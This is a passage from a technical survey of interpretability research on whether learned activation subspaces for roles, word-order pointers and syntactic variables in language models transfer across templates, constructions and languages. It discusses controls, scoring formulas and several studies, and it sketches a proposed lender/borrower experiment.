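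Reuse can therefore reject the hypothesis that two conditions use the same directions, but it cannot rule out an order pointer if the names appear in a fixed order within the test condition. A cross-condition swap can rule out an order pointer. However, a failed swap does not rule out a shared role direction, because a shift between templates can also cause the failure.

Transferring a difference instead of a value is one way to avoid the shift. Juan and colleagues first fitted a rotation and a scale factor to match the two subspaces. They then took the difference between source and base in the training condition, rotated and scaled it, and added it to a base in the test condition. This test is more lenient than unchanged transfer because the fit uses examples from both conditions. It can show that the model arranges a variable in the same way in both conditions, but along different directions.

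*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) also adds differences, which it estimates from average activations over many prompts. In its "leave-one-context-out" test, those prompts come only from languages other than the test language. For comparison, a "same-context-only" version uses prompts from the test language alone.

The source and base should also have different fillers, so that a copied answer is easy to spot. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how models separate what a character believes from what is true, using stories in which the character is wrong about an object's colour. They swapped the subspace between belief questions and reality questions, then checked whether the model gave the other colour from the base story or the colour from the source. Only the first result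 indicates that the subspace selects between belief and reality.

### Training on one condition or on all but one

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied seven constructions in which an object appears early in the sentence and leaves a gap after the verb, as in "I know who the man liked". They used DAS to train subspaces either on one construction (single-source training) or on six, with the seventh held out for testing (leave-one-out training).

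Single-source training fills the whole matrix, so it shows which conditions transfer to which. Leave-one-out training gives one result for each held-out condition and cannot show which training conditions produced it. But with leave-one-out training, a cue that works in only one of the six constructions is not enough to fit the training data.

But an order pointer can still work as a shortcut when the training set mixes conditions, because it fits pairs of two "lent" sentences and pairs of two "borrowed" ones. Some training pairs therefore have to combine a "lent" sentence with a "borrowed" one.

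The training set may also contain a condition very similar to the held-out one. For example, when "I wonder who the man liked" is held out, "I know who the man liked" remains in the training set. Holding out both would be a harder test.

Changing one thing at a time also makes a drop in score easier to explain. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, built a demanding test set with entirely new vocabulary and a new template for each construction, so a lower score on it could come from the words or the template. Separate test sets for new words and new templates would distinguish the two causes.

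### What each control excludes

A random subspace of the same rank serves as a baseline, showing how much of the effect comes from replacing any part of the vector. This baseline can be high. In one test in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a random direction produced the predicted answer 58% of the time, compared with 88% for a learned direction. A single random draw is also unreliable. In a related test that added random directions to the activation, three draws gave rates from 2% to 57%, so the researchers used 20 draws as their reference.

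The floor also depends on which directions the random subspace is drawn from. Juan and colleagues drew theirs from the directions along which activations in the test condition vary most. A subspace drawn from all 3,840 dimensions might contain little of that variation, which would make the floor too easy to beat.

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), a study of bilingual models, removes the variation along a subspace instead of swapping it, and measures how far accuracy falls. It compares the effect of removing a language's own subspace with the effects of removing the other language's subspace, a random subspace, and a subspace from a separately initialised model that learned the same task. The subspace from the separate model is an added control, which tests whether any model that solves the task ends up with interchangeable directions.

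Ungrammatical labels test whether a subspace affects words unrelated to the variable. The multilingual study keeps contexts such as "The man beside the car" and "The men beside the car", but scores the words "dog" and "run" instead of "is" and "are". A subspace for grammatical number should have little effect on these words. Unlike the control that Arora and colleagues used, this one trains no new subspace on the arbitrary words, so it checks one particular subspace rather than DAS in general.

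Testing transfer to an unrelated phenomenon checks whether the subspace carries any sort of information from early in the sentence to the end. High transfer to this control would suggest that the subspace is not specific to the variable. Boguraev and colleagues used subject-verb agreement because the distance between the relevant words is similar but there is no gap. Kumon and Yanaka used a fact, which country a capital belongs to, also at a similar distance.

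A subspace might also just favour one output over another. In the gap sentences, the model chooses between ending the sentence and adding a pronoun such as "him". Boguraev and colleagues therefore included control sentences with the same two continuations but no displaced object, where a full stop fits after "ran" and "him" fits after "liked". A subspace that only made full stops more likely would also score well on these sentences, which would show that it was favouring an output.

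New output labels test for the opposite problem, a subspace tied to the words used in training. The context stays the same, but the test scores other words that are also grammatical there. This is not always possible. The multilingual study found no alternative labels for pronoun gender that worked across its languages. Kumon and Yanaka used several output words for the gap constructions. For words that require a context such as negation, they used only "any" and "ever", because no others fitted all eight of their contexts.

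The last control restricts the test to items that the model answers correctly, because otherwise a low score could just mean that the model cannot do the task. Juan and colleagues filtered each format separately and, for matched comparisons, kept only the sums that the model solved in both text and image. The remaining items may be the easy ones, so the share of items kept also matters.

A correct answer can still come from a shortcut. Steele and colleagues compared accuracy between two orders of events. In one task, a Qwen model with three billion parameters reached 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which event came last. In a harder task about one character's view of another's belief, a model of that size scored 28% when the story mentioned two colours and 94% when the story mentioned only one, which the model could copy.

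### Lining up the tokens

A frozen subspace belongs to a token position, so the test condition needs a matching position. Researchers usually provide one by dividing all the sentences into the same slots. Boguraev and colleagues align their constructions by slots for the displaced element, the article, the noun and the verb, and leave out slots that have no counterpart.

Word order can prevent a test from comparing the same position across all languages. German and Dutch put the verb at the end of an embedded clause, so the multilingual study compares the verb position in its gap sentences only across the other five languages.

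For roles, the information available at each token also matters. In "Maya lent Omar a drill", the vector at "Maya" cannot encode that she is the lender, because the verb comes later. In "Ravi borrowed a saw from Lena", the verb comes before Lena's name, so her vector can encode the role. Comparing the two lenders' names would mix a difference in position with a difference in available information.

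Taking activations from the end of the prompt avoids much of this. Juan and colleagues chose the last token before the answer because it was the only position with the same meaning for text and images. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* gives every prompt the same ending at the same token positions, so differences between activations there can only come from the earlier text. Lending sentences can likewise share an ending such as "The lender is", though the vector at its last token may already contain the answer in late layers.

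### Three ways to score the same result

Raw effects are hard to compare because some conditions are easier to control than others. In the study of numbers, subspaces tested in their own training conditions produced the intended answer in 86% of swaps for subtraction in text but only 69% for subtraction in images. Researchers therefore rescale the transferred effect, in different ways. Here, X is the transferred effect, F is the random floor, T is the effect of the test condition's own subspace, and S is the effect of the transferred subspace in its training condition.

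Juan and colleagues score transfer as (X − F) / (T − F). A score of 1 means the borrowed subspace works as well as one trained in the test condition.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* scores transfer as (X − F) / (S − F), where 1 means the subspace is as effective in the new condition as in the old one.

Boguraev and colleagues use the plain ratio X / S, without subtracting a floor. This matters little for log odds-ratios, because a random direction scores close to zero. But if the floor were 0.30 and the training effect 0.90, a random subspace would score 0.33.

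Applied to the matrix at the start of this section, the formulas give these results.

| Score | "lent" subspace tested on "borrowed" | "borrowed" subspace tested on "lent" |
|---|---|---|
| (X − F) / (T − F) | 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83 | 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 |
| (X − F) / (S − F) | 0.25 / 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.33 |
| X / S | 0.55 / 0.90 = 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.60 = 1.17 |

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* set 0.7 in advance as the minimum score for a shared mechanism, and called lower scores partial if they were well above the floor. By that standard, the "lent" subspace passes under the first formula and fails under the other two. Which template looks like the better source also depends on the ceiling, since the "lent" subspace transfers better under the first formula and the "borrowed" subspace under the other two. In the study that set the 0.7 threshold, the choice of ceiling made little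 difference because every subspace scored 1.00 in its own condition.

The first formula is better for testing whether two conditions use the same directions, because it allows for a test condition that is hard to control. To measure how much control is lost in transfer, the second is better. If the floor were zero, a subspace from text subtraction that matched the image condition's own 69% would score 1.00 under the first formula and only 0.80 under the second. Both formulas become unstable when the ceiling is close to the floor. With a floor of 0.30 and a ceiling of 0.36, changing the outcome of three swaps in a hundred moves the score by 0.5. Publishing the raw matrix lets readers see when this happens.

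Both ceilings also depend on how well DAS was trained. *Whose Effect Is It?* measures two effects that involve no learned subspace: how far the answer moves when the whole input changes, and how far it moves when the experimenter replaces the whole vector at the chosen place. Reporting these alongside the scores would show whether a learned ceiling is unusually high.

### A proposed test for lenders and borrowers

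This design is a proposal, and its results are predictions. It concerns the role being asked about, at the last token of "The lender is" or "The borrower is".

The verbs "lend" and "borrow", each in the active and passive voice, give four English sentence forms. Together, these forms distinguish the lender from both the first person named and the agent, the person who does the lending or borrowing. The base is "Maya lent a drill to Omar. The borrower is", and its answer is Omar. Each source below is followed by "The lender is".

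| Source | Queried role | Order pointer | Agent or not | Answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Carl lent a ladder to Dora." | Maya | Maya | Maya | Carl |
| "A ladder was lent to Dora by Carl." | Maya | Omar | Maya | Carl |
| "Dora borrowed a ladder from Carl." | Maya | Omar | Omar | Carl |
| "A ladder was borrowed from Carl by Dora." | Maya | Maya | Omar | Carl |

If the subspace had no effect, Omar would remain in every row. Half of the sources should contain the question of who gets the ladder back, so that the word "lender" in the question can't serve as a shortcut.

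A German version would test the role with different words. The verb would also be a weaker cue, because "leihen" can mean either "lend" or "borrow". "Maya lieh Omar eine Säge" means "Maya lent Omar a saw", and "Omar lieh sich von Maya eine Säge" means "Omar borrowed a saw from Maya".

Among other kinds of role, the nearest case is a sale, where the seller replaces the lender and the buyer replaces the borrower. A more distant case is "Maya believes the box is full, but Omar has seen that it is empty", followed by a question about who is mistaken or who is right. The lender has no obvious counterpart here, so a cross-condition swap has no clear prediction, but reuse still has one. A control with no such roles could be "Maya is in the kitchen and Omar is in the garden", followed by a question about who is in one of those places, which also has a name as its answer.

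Four sentence forms, two languages and two kinds of exchange make 16 training conditions. The experimenter would use the same layer and rank for all of them, train each subspace from three starting points, and set the floor with at least 20 random subspaces. A condition would enter the matrix only if the model answered at least 80% of its items correctly for each role the questions asked about. The experimenter would report both ceilings and use 0.7 as the threshold for each.

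The next table gives the predicted reuse scores for a subspace trained on "lent" sentences in English. Each test condition keeps the order of the names fixed.

| What the subspace represents | Other English lending sentences | German lending | Seller and buyer | Believer and observer | Kitchen and garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cue found only in the training template | low | low | low | low | low |
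| Lender or borrower, in English only | high | low | low | low | low |
| Lender or borrower, in either language | high | high | low | low | low |
| Giver or receiver | high | high | high | low | low |
| Any participant role | high | high | high | high | low |
| Order of mention | high | high | high | high | high |

High scores in the first four columns would look like strong evidence for a general role variable. If the kitchen sentences also scored high, the explanation could be order of mention or a general mechanism for picking out whichever person a question describes. The swaps with the passive "lent" source and the active "borrowed" source would separate these two, since an order pointer gives Omar for both and the general mechanism should give Maya.

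## Does a subspace found in one story work in reworded or new stories?

The closest evidence on stories comes from the belief-tracking study by Prakash and colleagues, which found the same sequence of steps at similar layers in two quite different sets of stories. However, different subspaces carried the information in each set, and that information was mainly order of mention rather than a role.

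### Ordering IDs and lookbacks

The main dataset, CausalToM, consists of short stories. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant, where Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the rules of the task, characters know only about actions they performed or saw. The model should therefore answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model in the study, answered 95% of these questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72% correctly.

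Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives every character, object and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are "first", while Carla, the cup and the coffee are "second". They credit the idea to Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui, who found an order subspace in sentences such as "Box Z contains coffee". Dai and colleagues could change which contents a model assigned to a box by editing this subspace.

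The model uses the IDs in an operation that the researchers call a lookback. It copies one piece of information to two places: an earlier token, where the copy serves as an address, and a later token, where it serves as a pointer. Attention at the later token finds the address that matches the pointer and brings forward whatever lies beside it. A question about beliefs takes two lookbacks:

- The binding lookback finds the position of the right drink. The vector at "coffee" holds the IDs of Carla and the cup as its address, with coffee's own ID beside them. A question about Carla and the cup produces the pointer "second character, second object", which matches this address and retrieves "second". A question about Bob and the cup produces "first character, second object", which matches neither drink, so the answer is "unknown".
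- The answer lookback turns the position into a word. It uses "second" as a new pointer, finds the second drink and retrieves "coffee".

The main evidence for the answer lookback comes from swapping a vector from a "tea" story into a "coffee" story. The model answered "beer" when the swap was made at layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when it was made after layer 56. Neither story produced "beer" without the swap, so the swap at the earlier layers cannot have copied an answer. The lookup must therefore happen between layers 52 and 56. Swapping only the learned subspace had the same effects as swapping the whole vector.

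Another swap tested the binding lookback. The base question was about Carla and the cup, and the source had the same two sentences in reverse order, so Carla acted first. The researchers replaced the vector at "beer" in the base with the vector at "beer" in the source, and did the same for "coffee". This changed the order information for each drink but not its word or owner. If the vector at "beer" had encoded its owner by name, the answer would have stayed "coffee". When the swap was made at layers 33 to 38, the answer changed to "beer", because "beer" now had the address "second character, second object".

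An ordering ID is not a thematic or social role. Bob and Carla both fill a container in these stories, so there is no difference in role for the model to represent. When "Maya lent Omar a drill" is reworded as "Omar borrowed a drill from Maya", the two people swap ordering IDs but keep their roles.

Other CausalToM stories come closer to an epistemic role because they add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", so Bob should know about the coffee. The researchers took vectors from a story with this sentence, inserted them into one where Bob could not see Carla, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to "coffee". The answer changed when they replaced the vectors at the visibility sentence's tokens in layers 10 to 23, or at the question and answer tokens after layer 31. In the layers between, it changed only when they replaced the vectors at both groups of tokens.

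They explain this as a visibility lookback, in which a new address without its matching pointer, or the reverse, retrieves nothing. Because there were only two characters, they could not establish exactly what the lookback retrieves. Their best guess is that it retrieves the observed character's ordering ID, which would make even this mechanism depend on order.

The experiments gave similar results in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, though the researchers swapped only whole vectors in these two models to save computation. In the Qwen model, the two basic lookbacks also worked in stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks.

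### The same steps in BigToM, in different subspaces

Prakash and colleagues tested the answer pointer on BigToM, an existing benchmark with more varied stories, by pairing unrelated stories. In one pair, the base story's answer was "almond milk", the second of its two possibilities, and the source story's answer was "thrilling plot", the first of its two. When they replaced the base's final-token vector with the source's, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered "oat milk", the first possibility in the base story. The value "first" therefore had the same meaning in both stories.

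They also attached a question about a character from one story to a different story, and the model answered "unknown". When they replaced the vector at the character's name with the one from the run on that character's own story, the model named a state from the text instead. This worked between layers 9 and 28.

The layers were similar in the two datasets:

| What the swap changes | Layers in CausalToM | Layers in BigToM |
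|---|---|---|
| Pointer to the answer, at the final token | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Answer word, at the final token | after 56 | after 59 |
| Who can see whom, at the visibility sentence | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Who can see whom, at the question | after 31 | after 26 |

All these BigToM results come from rerunning the analysis with whole vectors. The researchers do not report swapping a subspace learned on CausalToM in a BigToM story. The main experiments used 80 pairs of stories each, but the BigToM appendix does not give the number of items. The researchers call the BigToM results preliminary because the stories did not allow them to repeat every experiment.

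They report that the two datasets do not share subspaces. The pointer to the answer at the final token has the same meaning in both, but the subspaces that carry it "differ significantly". They give no measure of the difference and leave its cause to future work.

This is a reason not to assume that a subspace will transfer just because the mechanism does. But it doesn't show that transfer fails, because swapping along two different subspaces can have the same effect. Suppose the pointer in BigToM lies along the direction (1, 0) and the CausalToM subspace is the direction (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees away. If source and base differ by 10 along the first direction, swapping along the second moves the base by 6.4 along the first, which may be enough to change the answer.

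The method used to find the subspaces may also exaggerate the difference between them. It selects from the singular vectors of recorded activations, which depend on the stories used. If the researchers computed these vectors separately for each dataset, the two subspaces would differ somewhat even if the model used identical directions in both. Swapping the activations' components in the CausalToM subspace between two BigToM stories would show whether that subspace also works in BigToM.

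### Does similarity of direction predict transfer?

The most extensive evidence on this question concerns function vectors, which differ from swapped subspaces in several ways. A function vector represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The experimenter averages the model's activations at the last token over prompts that include worked examples of the task, and subtracts the average over prompts without examples. The result, f, is then added to the activation h for a new prompt, with a multiplier α for its strength:

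h′ = h + αf.

A function vector is the same for every prompt, whereas the change made by a subspace swap depends on the source and base inputs and is zero if they already agree along the chosen directions. A function vector succeeds if the model performs the task correctly, but a swap succeeds only if the model gives the answer that a causal model predicts for that pair of inputs. Experiments with function vectors can therefore show whether a direction keeps its effect when the wording changes, but they cannot distinguish a role from an order pointer.

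*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested them on 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?". Applying a vector from each template to the other seven gave 56 transfers per task in each model, and 4,032 in all. The table shows accuracy for some of the tasks in the base Llama-3.1-8B model.

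| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| First letter | 35.7% | 34.0% |

Most vectors lost little accuracy on other templates. Transfer was no better between templates of the same style, such as two questions, than between templates of different styles. It depended much more on how well a vector worked on its own template, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models.

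Nadaf found that the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors barely predicted transfer accuracy, with correlations from −0.20 to 0.13 depending on the model. The task alone explained between 40% and 59% of the variation in accuracy, and adding cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. An earlier study of three tasks had found a correlation of −0.57, which would suggest that more similar vectors transferred worse, but on two of those tasks the vectors hardly worked even on their own templates.

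The transfer accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because Nadaf reports the best result over all layers and multipliers. Every template also contains a word that identifies the task, such as "antonym", so the new prompt already names the task the vector is meant to induce. A vector that only strengthened the model's response to that instruction would transfer well too. This problem affects the finding about similarity less, and that finding suggests that measuring the angles between the CausalToM and BigToM subspaces would be a poor substitute for a swap.

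### Rewording the prompt

The claim that swapped subspaces still work after rewording goes back to the first use of Boundless DAS, in a 2023 study of Alpaca by Wu and colleagues. They compared four hypotheses about how the model decides whether an amount lies between two prices. In two of them, the model checks the amount against the lower price or against both prices, and IIA for these reached at least 85%, Alpaca's own accuracy on the task. For the other two, one based on the midpoint of the range and one that treats the range as a single unit, IIA peaked at about 72%. They concluded that the alignment with the variables in the first two hypotheses was robust to changes in inputs and instructions. This was early evidence that a learned subspace need not be specific to one prompt, though the task involved comparing prices, not relations between people.

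A more recent study also varied the wording, but in a way that tests something else. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". The correct answer depends on the sign of

(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two numerals and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units. In this example, the numerals contribute 1.96 and the units −2, so the sum is −0.04 and 1.2 m is larger.

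They used DAS to look for the two differences in brackets. Each intervention took the numeral difference from one source and the unit difference from another, and their sum determined the predicted answer. In Qwen3-4B-Base, IIA for metric lengths was 88–94% at layers 8 to 20, compared with 50% by chance. Other hypotheses did worse, including one in which the model first converts both quantities to a common scale.

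To check the effect of wording, the researchers compared prompts that mention the quantities after the question, as above, with prompts that mention them first, as in "Between 110 cm and 1.2 m, which is larger?". The two differences gave the highest IIA under both wordings. In the prompts that begin with "Between", the swap occurs at the second unit, before the word "larger", so it acts on something the model computes before the prompt has fully specified the question.

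This check shows that the same hypothesis fits best under each wording. The researchers report each wording's scores separately and did not test a subspace found under one wording on the other, so the check doesn't show whether the same directions work under both. The explanation also generalised in BigToM, where transfer of the subspace was likewise not tested.

The study also suggests that a subspace may match a hypothesis even if the model doesn't follow that hypothesis exactly. When the quantities were almost equal, the correct sum explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preference, while two rough cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%.

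### Swaps from unfamiliar inputs into familiar ones

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) applied learned subspaces to changed prompts to predict whether a model would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. They reasoned that a model that solves a task by computing certain variables should be right when it computes them on a new input and usually wrong when it does not.

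One of their tasks used the sentence about Mary and John, where the variable is whether the correct name comes first or second. They learned the subspace with DAS on familiar sentences. Then they changed the sentences, for example by using names from another language, which lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 98% to 83%. For each changed sentence, they took the value in the subspace and inserted it into several familiar sentences that the model had answered correctly. If the value was "first", the model should give the first name in each familiar sentence. The more often it did, the more likely they judged its answer to the changed sentence to be correct. They call this counterfactual simulation, which amounts to a cross-condition swap with an unchanged subspace.

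They scored the predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. For names in another language, counterfactual simulation reached 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the best prediction from the model's output probabilities.

The researchers tried ten such changes over five tasks, and counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for eight of the ten. In a test of facts about entities, it scored 0.939 when they translated the prompts. In the price task that Wu and colleagues had used with Alpaca, it scored 0.856 when they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, against 0.631 for output probabilities. When they rephrased the template of an instruction-following task, it scored only 0.772, and output probabilities did almost as well, at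 0.739.

The result for names suggests that a subspace for order of mention can still represent that order when the names are in another language. But AUC measures how well the method ranks correct answers above wrong ones, not how often the swaps work. If the swap succeeded in 3 of 10 familiar sentences for every correct answer and in none for every wrong answer, the AUC would be a perfect 1, even though most swaps from correctly answered inputs had failed. Measuring how well the subspace transfers would also require the IIA for the changed inputs that the model answers correctly.

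Huang and colleagues also found that features with higher IIA on familiar inputs were generally better at predicting correctness on new inputs, but this relation disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some features in early layers had a strong causal effect but predicted correctness poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

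### When there was nothing to transfer

A low score on new inputs is evidence of failed transfer only if the subspace worked on the old ones. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports a search for a carried digit in two versions of a model. IIA was only 3.1% and 9.4% on the 256 tuning pairs, even though each subspace filled about half of the 4,096 dimensions. The held-out IIA of 1.6% and 12.5% is therefore not evidence that the variable failed to generalise to new sums.

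The criterion was strict, because a swap had to change one digit of the answer and leave all the others unchanged. In the version that scored 1.6%, swaps left the other digits unchanged in only 62.5% of cases. The search found no subspace that reliably controlled the carry, although the activations did contain some information about it. At the end of the prompt, linear probes identified the incoming carry with average accuracies of 71% and 74% in the two versions, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

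A transfer score, calculated as held-out IIA divided by IIA on the earlier pairs, would hide this. The score is 0.5 for one version and 1.3 for the other, so the second would appear to have transferred perfectly.

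## Does it survive a change of sentence construction or language?

"The tiger punched the panther" and "The panther was punched by the tiger" describe the same event. The tiger is the agent in both, but it comes first in one sentence and last in the other, so the pair separates role from word order and grammatical subject. Most researchers who studied this contrast compared whole activations or trained classifiers on them. The experiments that apply a DAS subspace to a new construction or language concern grammatical relations, such as subject-verb agreement, so they support the transfer of participant roles only by analogy.

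### Agent and patient in active and passive sentences

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", along with variants of each. The variants include a passive sentence with the same roles ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active sentence with the roles reversed ("The author saved the lawyer"). The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the activations for each variant and the original sentence, taken at the full stop or, in BERT, at a special token that stands for the whole sentence.

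In all four models (BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B), the representation of the original sentence was more similar to that of the sentence with reversed roles than to that of the passive with the same roles. The 117 people who rated pairs of these sentences judged the passive to be more similar to the original.

This result compares whole activations, so a role could still have its own subspace. Suppose one direction encodes the roles, with values 1 and −1, and another encodes the construction, with 3 for active and −3 for passive. The original is (1, 3), the role-reversed sentence is (−1, 3) and the passive is (1, −3). The original has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the role-reversed sentence and −0.8 with the passive, the same order that Denning and colleagues found. But swapping the first coordinate would reverse the roles perfectly in both constructions.

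In their second experiment, the researchers looked for role information in any part of the activation. In simple active and passive sentences, the order of the nouns and the word "by" are enough for a classifier to detect whether two sentences have the same roles, so they used 12 constructions, including "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They treated the man as agent and the woman as patient, though linguists usually call her the recipient. They trained a linear classifier on ten constructions to detect whether two sentences assigned these roles in the same way, then tested it on the other two. They repeated this for all 66 possible test pairs.

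Accuracy was mostly below 60%, with chance at 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two constructions the researchers held out. If the classifier had learned the role, its accuracy would not depend so much on that choice.

Some attention heads in BERT did better. The best reached 79% accuracy, which hardly changed with the number of grammatical differences between the two sentences. In most constructions, attention from the verb went more to the agent than to the patient, wherever the agent appeared in the sentence. The researchers examined heads only in BERT because their method needed attention from earlier words to later ones, which the other three models do not have.

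Denning and colleagues did not swap subspaces or alter activations in any other way, so their results cannot show whether the models use the information in those heads, or whether a swap would transfer a role from active to passive sentences.

Other work describes how a sentence vector might combine roles and fillers. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, approximated the vector at the full stop as a sum of terms, one for each word paired with its position (subject, verb or object). The approximation captured more than 60% of the variation in three language models. But every sentence followed the template "the actor will see the chef", in which the subject is always the agent, so the approximation would fit equally well if the model paired the words with agent and patient instead.

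In *A Bag of Concepts?* (November 2026), Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues separated role from position by writing sets of four sentences in which the same person is agent or patient and comes first or second. The constructions included actives, passives, clefts, relative clauses and datives. In Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma-3 models, linear classifiers identified the person's role from the residual stream almost perfectly.

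This looks far better than the earlier result, but the tests differ. Dawlah and colleagues held out pairs of nouns, so their classifiers had seen every type of construction during training. Denning and colleagues tested on constructions left out of training, and used older, much smaller models. To find out whether newer models have a role direction that generalises across constructions, someone would have to train Dawlah and colleagues' classifiers on active sentences alone and test them on passive ones.

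Dawlah and colleagues also intervened on the activation by adding or subtracting a fitted direction that distinguishes agent from patient, and asked questions such as "Who treated someone?". The intervention might change the role, or it might just make one person's name a more likely answer. To tell these apart, they compared its effects on a sentence where the person is the agent and one where the person is the patient.

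Suppose the log odds of naming the doctor are 2 when the doctor is the agent and −2 when the doctor is the patient. If a push raises them to 3 and −1, the gap is still 4, so the push has favoured the name equally in both cases. If it raises them to 2.2 and 1, the gap shrinks to 1.2, because the push mainly affects the sentence where the doctor is the patient and the role can still change. In two of the three models, pushes changed the answers in the intended direction but did not shrink the gap more than control pushes of the same strength, such as pushes along a random direction.

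The researchers were mainly interested in a small part of the residual stream, made up of directions linked to vocabulary words, that other work had proposed for monitoring a model's thoughts. Classifiers recovered less role information from it than from a random subspace of the same rank, so most of the role information in the full residual stream seems to lie outside those directions.

### New words in familiar roles

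An earlier study, *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* (Petty, Wilson and Frank, 2022), looked at the predictions of BERT and two related models and found that they generalised well across constructions. It tested them on the theme (the thing given) and the recipient. The dog is the recipient in "I gave the dog the ball" and becomes the subject in "The dog was given the ball". This passive is a demanding case because the subject of a more common passive, such as "The ball was thrown", is the theme.

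They added two invented words to each model's vocabulary. "Thax" was always a theme and "ricket" always a recipient, as in "I gave the ricket a box". They trained only the vectors for these two words, on four sentences, and then asked each model which word fitted each blank in sentences such as "A ___ was given the ___".

After training on active sentences of this kind, the three models chose the right word at least 97.5% of the time in the corresponding passives. They also did well when the frame changed to "gave the ___ to the ___", though the smallest model fell to 80% for themes in the passive.

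Changing the verb caused more errors. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with a different training procedure, learned the words in sentences with "give" and was then tested on them in sentences with "tell". In the frame "told the ___ to the ___" and its passive, it chose the right word for the theme in only 15–45% of cases, but for the recipient in more than 90%.

Petty and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned that a "ricket" is the kind of thing that receives gifts, usually a living being. The models could then place the word correctly in many constructions without a shared representation of the recipient role. This would also explain why recipients were easier than themes, which are less restricted in the kind of thing they can be.

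*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment that fits this explanation. The experiment used a new verb with nouns that were equally likely as subject or object, so the nouns gave no such hint. With these nouns, BERT-family models failed to extend the verb from active to passive sentences. The same review describes a Korean version of GPT-2 that classified thematic roles well only in some conditions. The model seemed to depend on two rules of thumb, that the agent comes first and that it has the nominative case ending.

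### Displaced objects in seven English constructions

The best evidence that a learned subspace can work in other constructions is the study of displaced objects by Boguraev and colleagues. The variable is whether the sentence contains an object before its verb, such as "who" in "I know who the man liked". A direction that encodes this variable need not distinguish the person who likes from the person liked.

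The table gives an example of each construction and its counterpart without a gap. The last column gives the number of times the researchers found the construction in 16,622 English sentences.

| Construction | With a displaced object | Without one | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him. | 308, with the next row |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him. | see above |
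| Main question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him? | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was… | The boy and the man liked him. | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was… | That the man liked it… | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy. | 6 |

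The researchers learned one direction at each word position and layer of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. In leave-one-out training, a direction learned on six constructions had a significantly larger effect on the seventh than on either of two controls, subject-verb agreement and sentences with intransitive verbs. The effect was larger at every position in one-clause sentences and at nearly every position in two-clause sentences. Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results.

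The experiment also varied whether the displaced object was a person or a thing, which should make no difference to the grammar. The next table shows the average log odds-ratio at each position, how much higher it was when training had included the test construction, and how much higher it was when training and test objects were both people or both things. The researchers coded a match as 1 and a mismatch as −1, so the gains are twice their regression coefficients.

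| Position | Average effect | Gain from a familiar construction | Gain from matching animacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced word | 1.93 | 1.34 | 2.16 |
| "the" | 2.70 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Subject noun | 1.87 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| Verb | 9.06 | 0.52 (not significant) | 4.26 |

At three of the four positions, changing from a person to a thing reduced transfer more than changing to an unfamiliar construction did. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in psychology, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily when words are also repeated.

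However, the paper's example sentences about things differ from those about people in more than animacy. They also replace "who" with "what", "liked" with "built" and, in most constructions, "him" with "it" as the word the model should predict. Some of the lost effect may come from the new output word. This is a reason to vary the people and objects separately from the construction when testing a role subspace.

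### Which constructions give and which receive?

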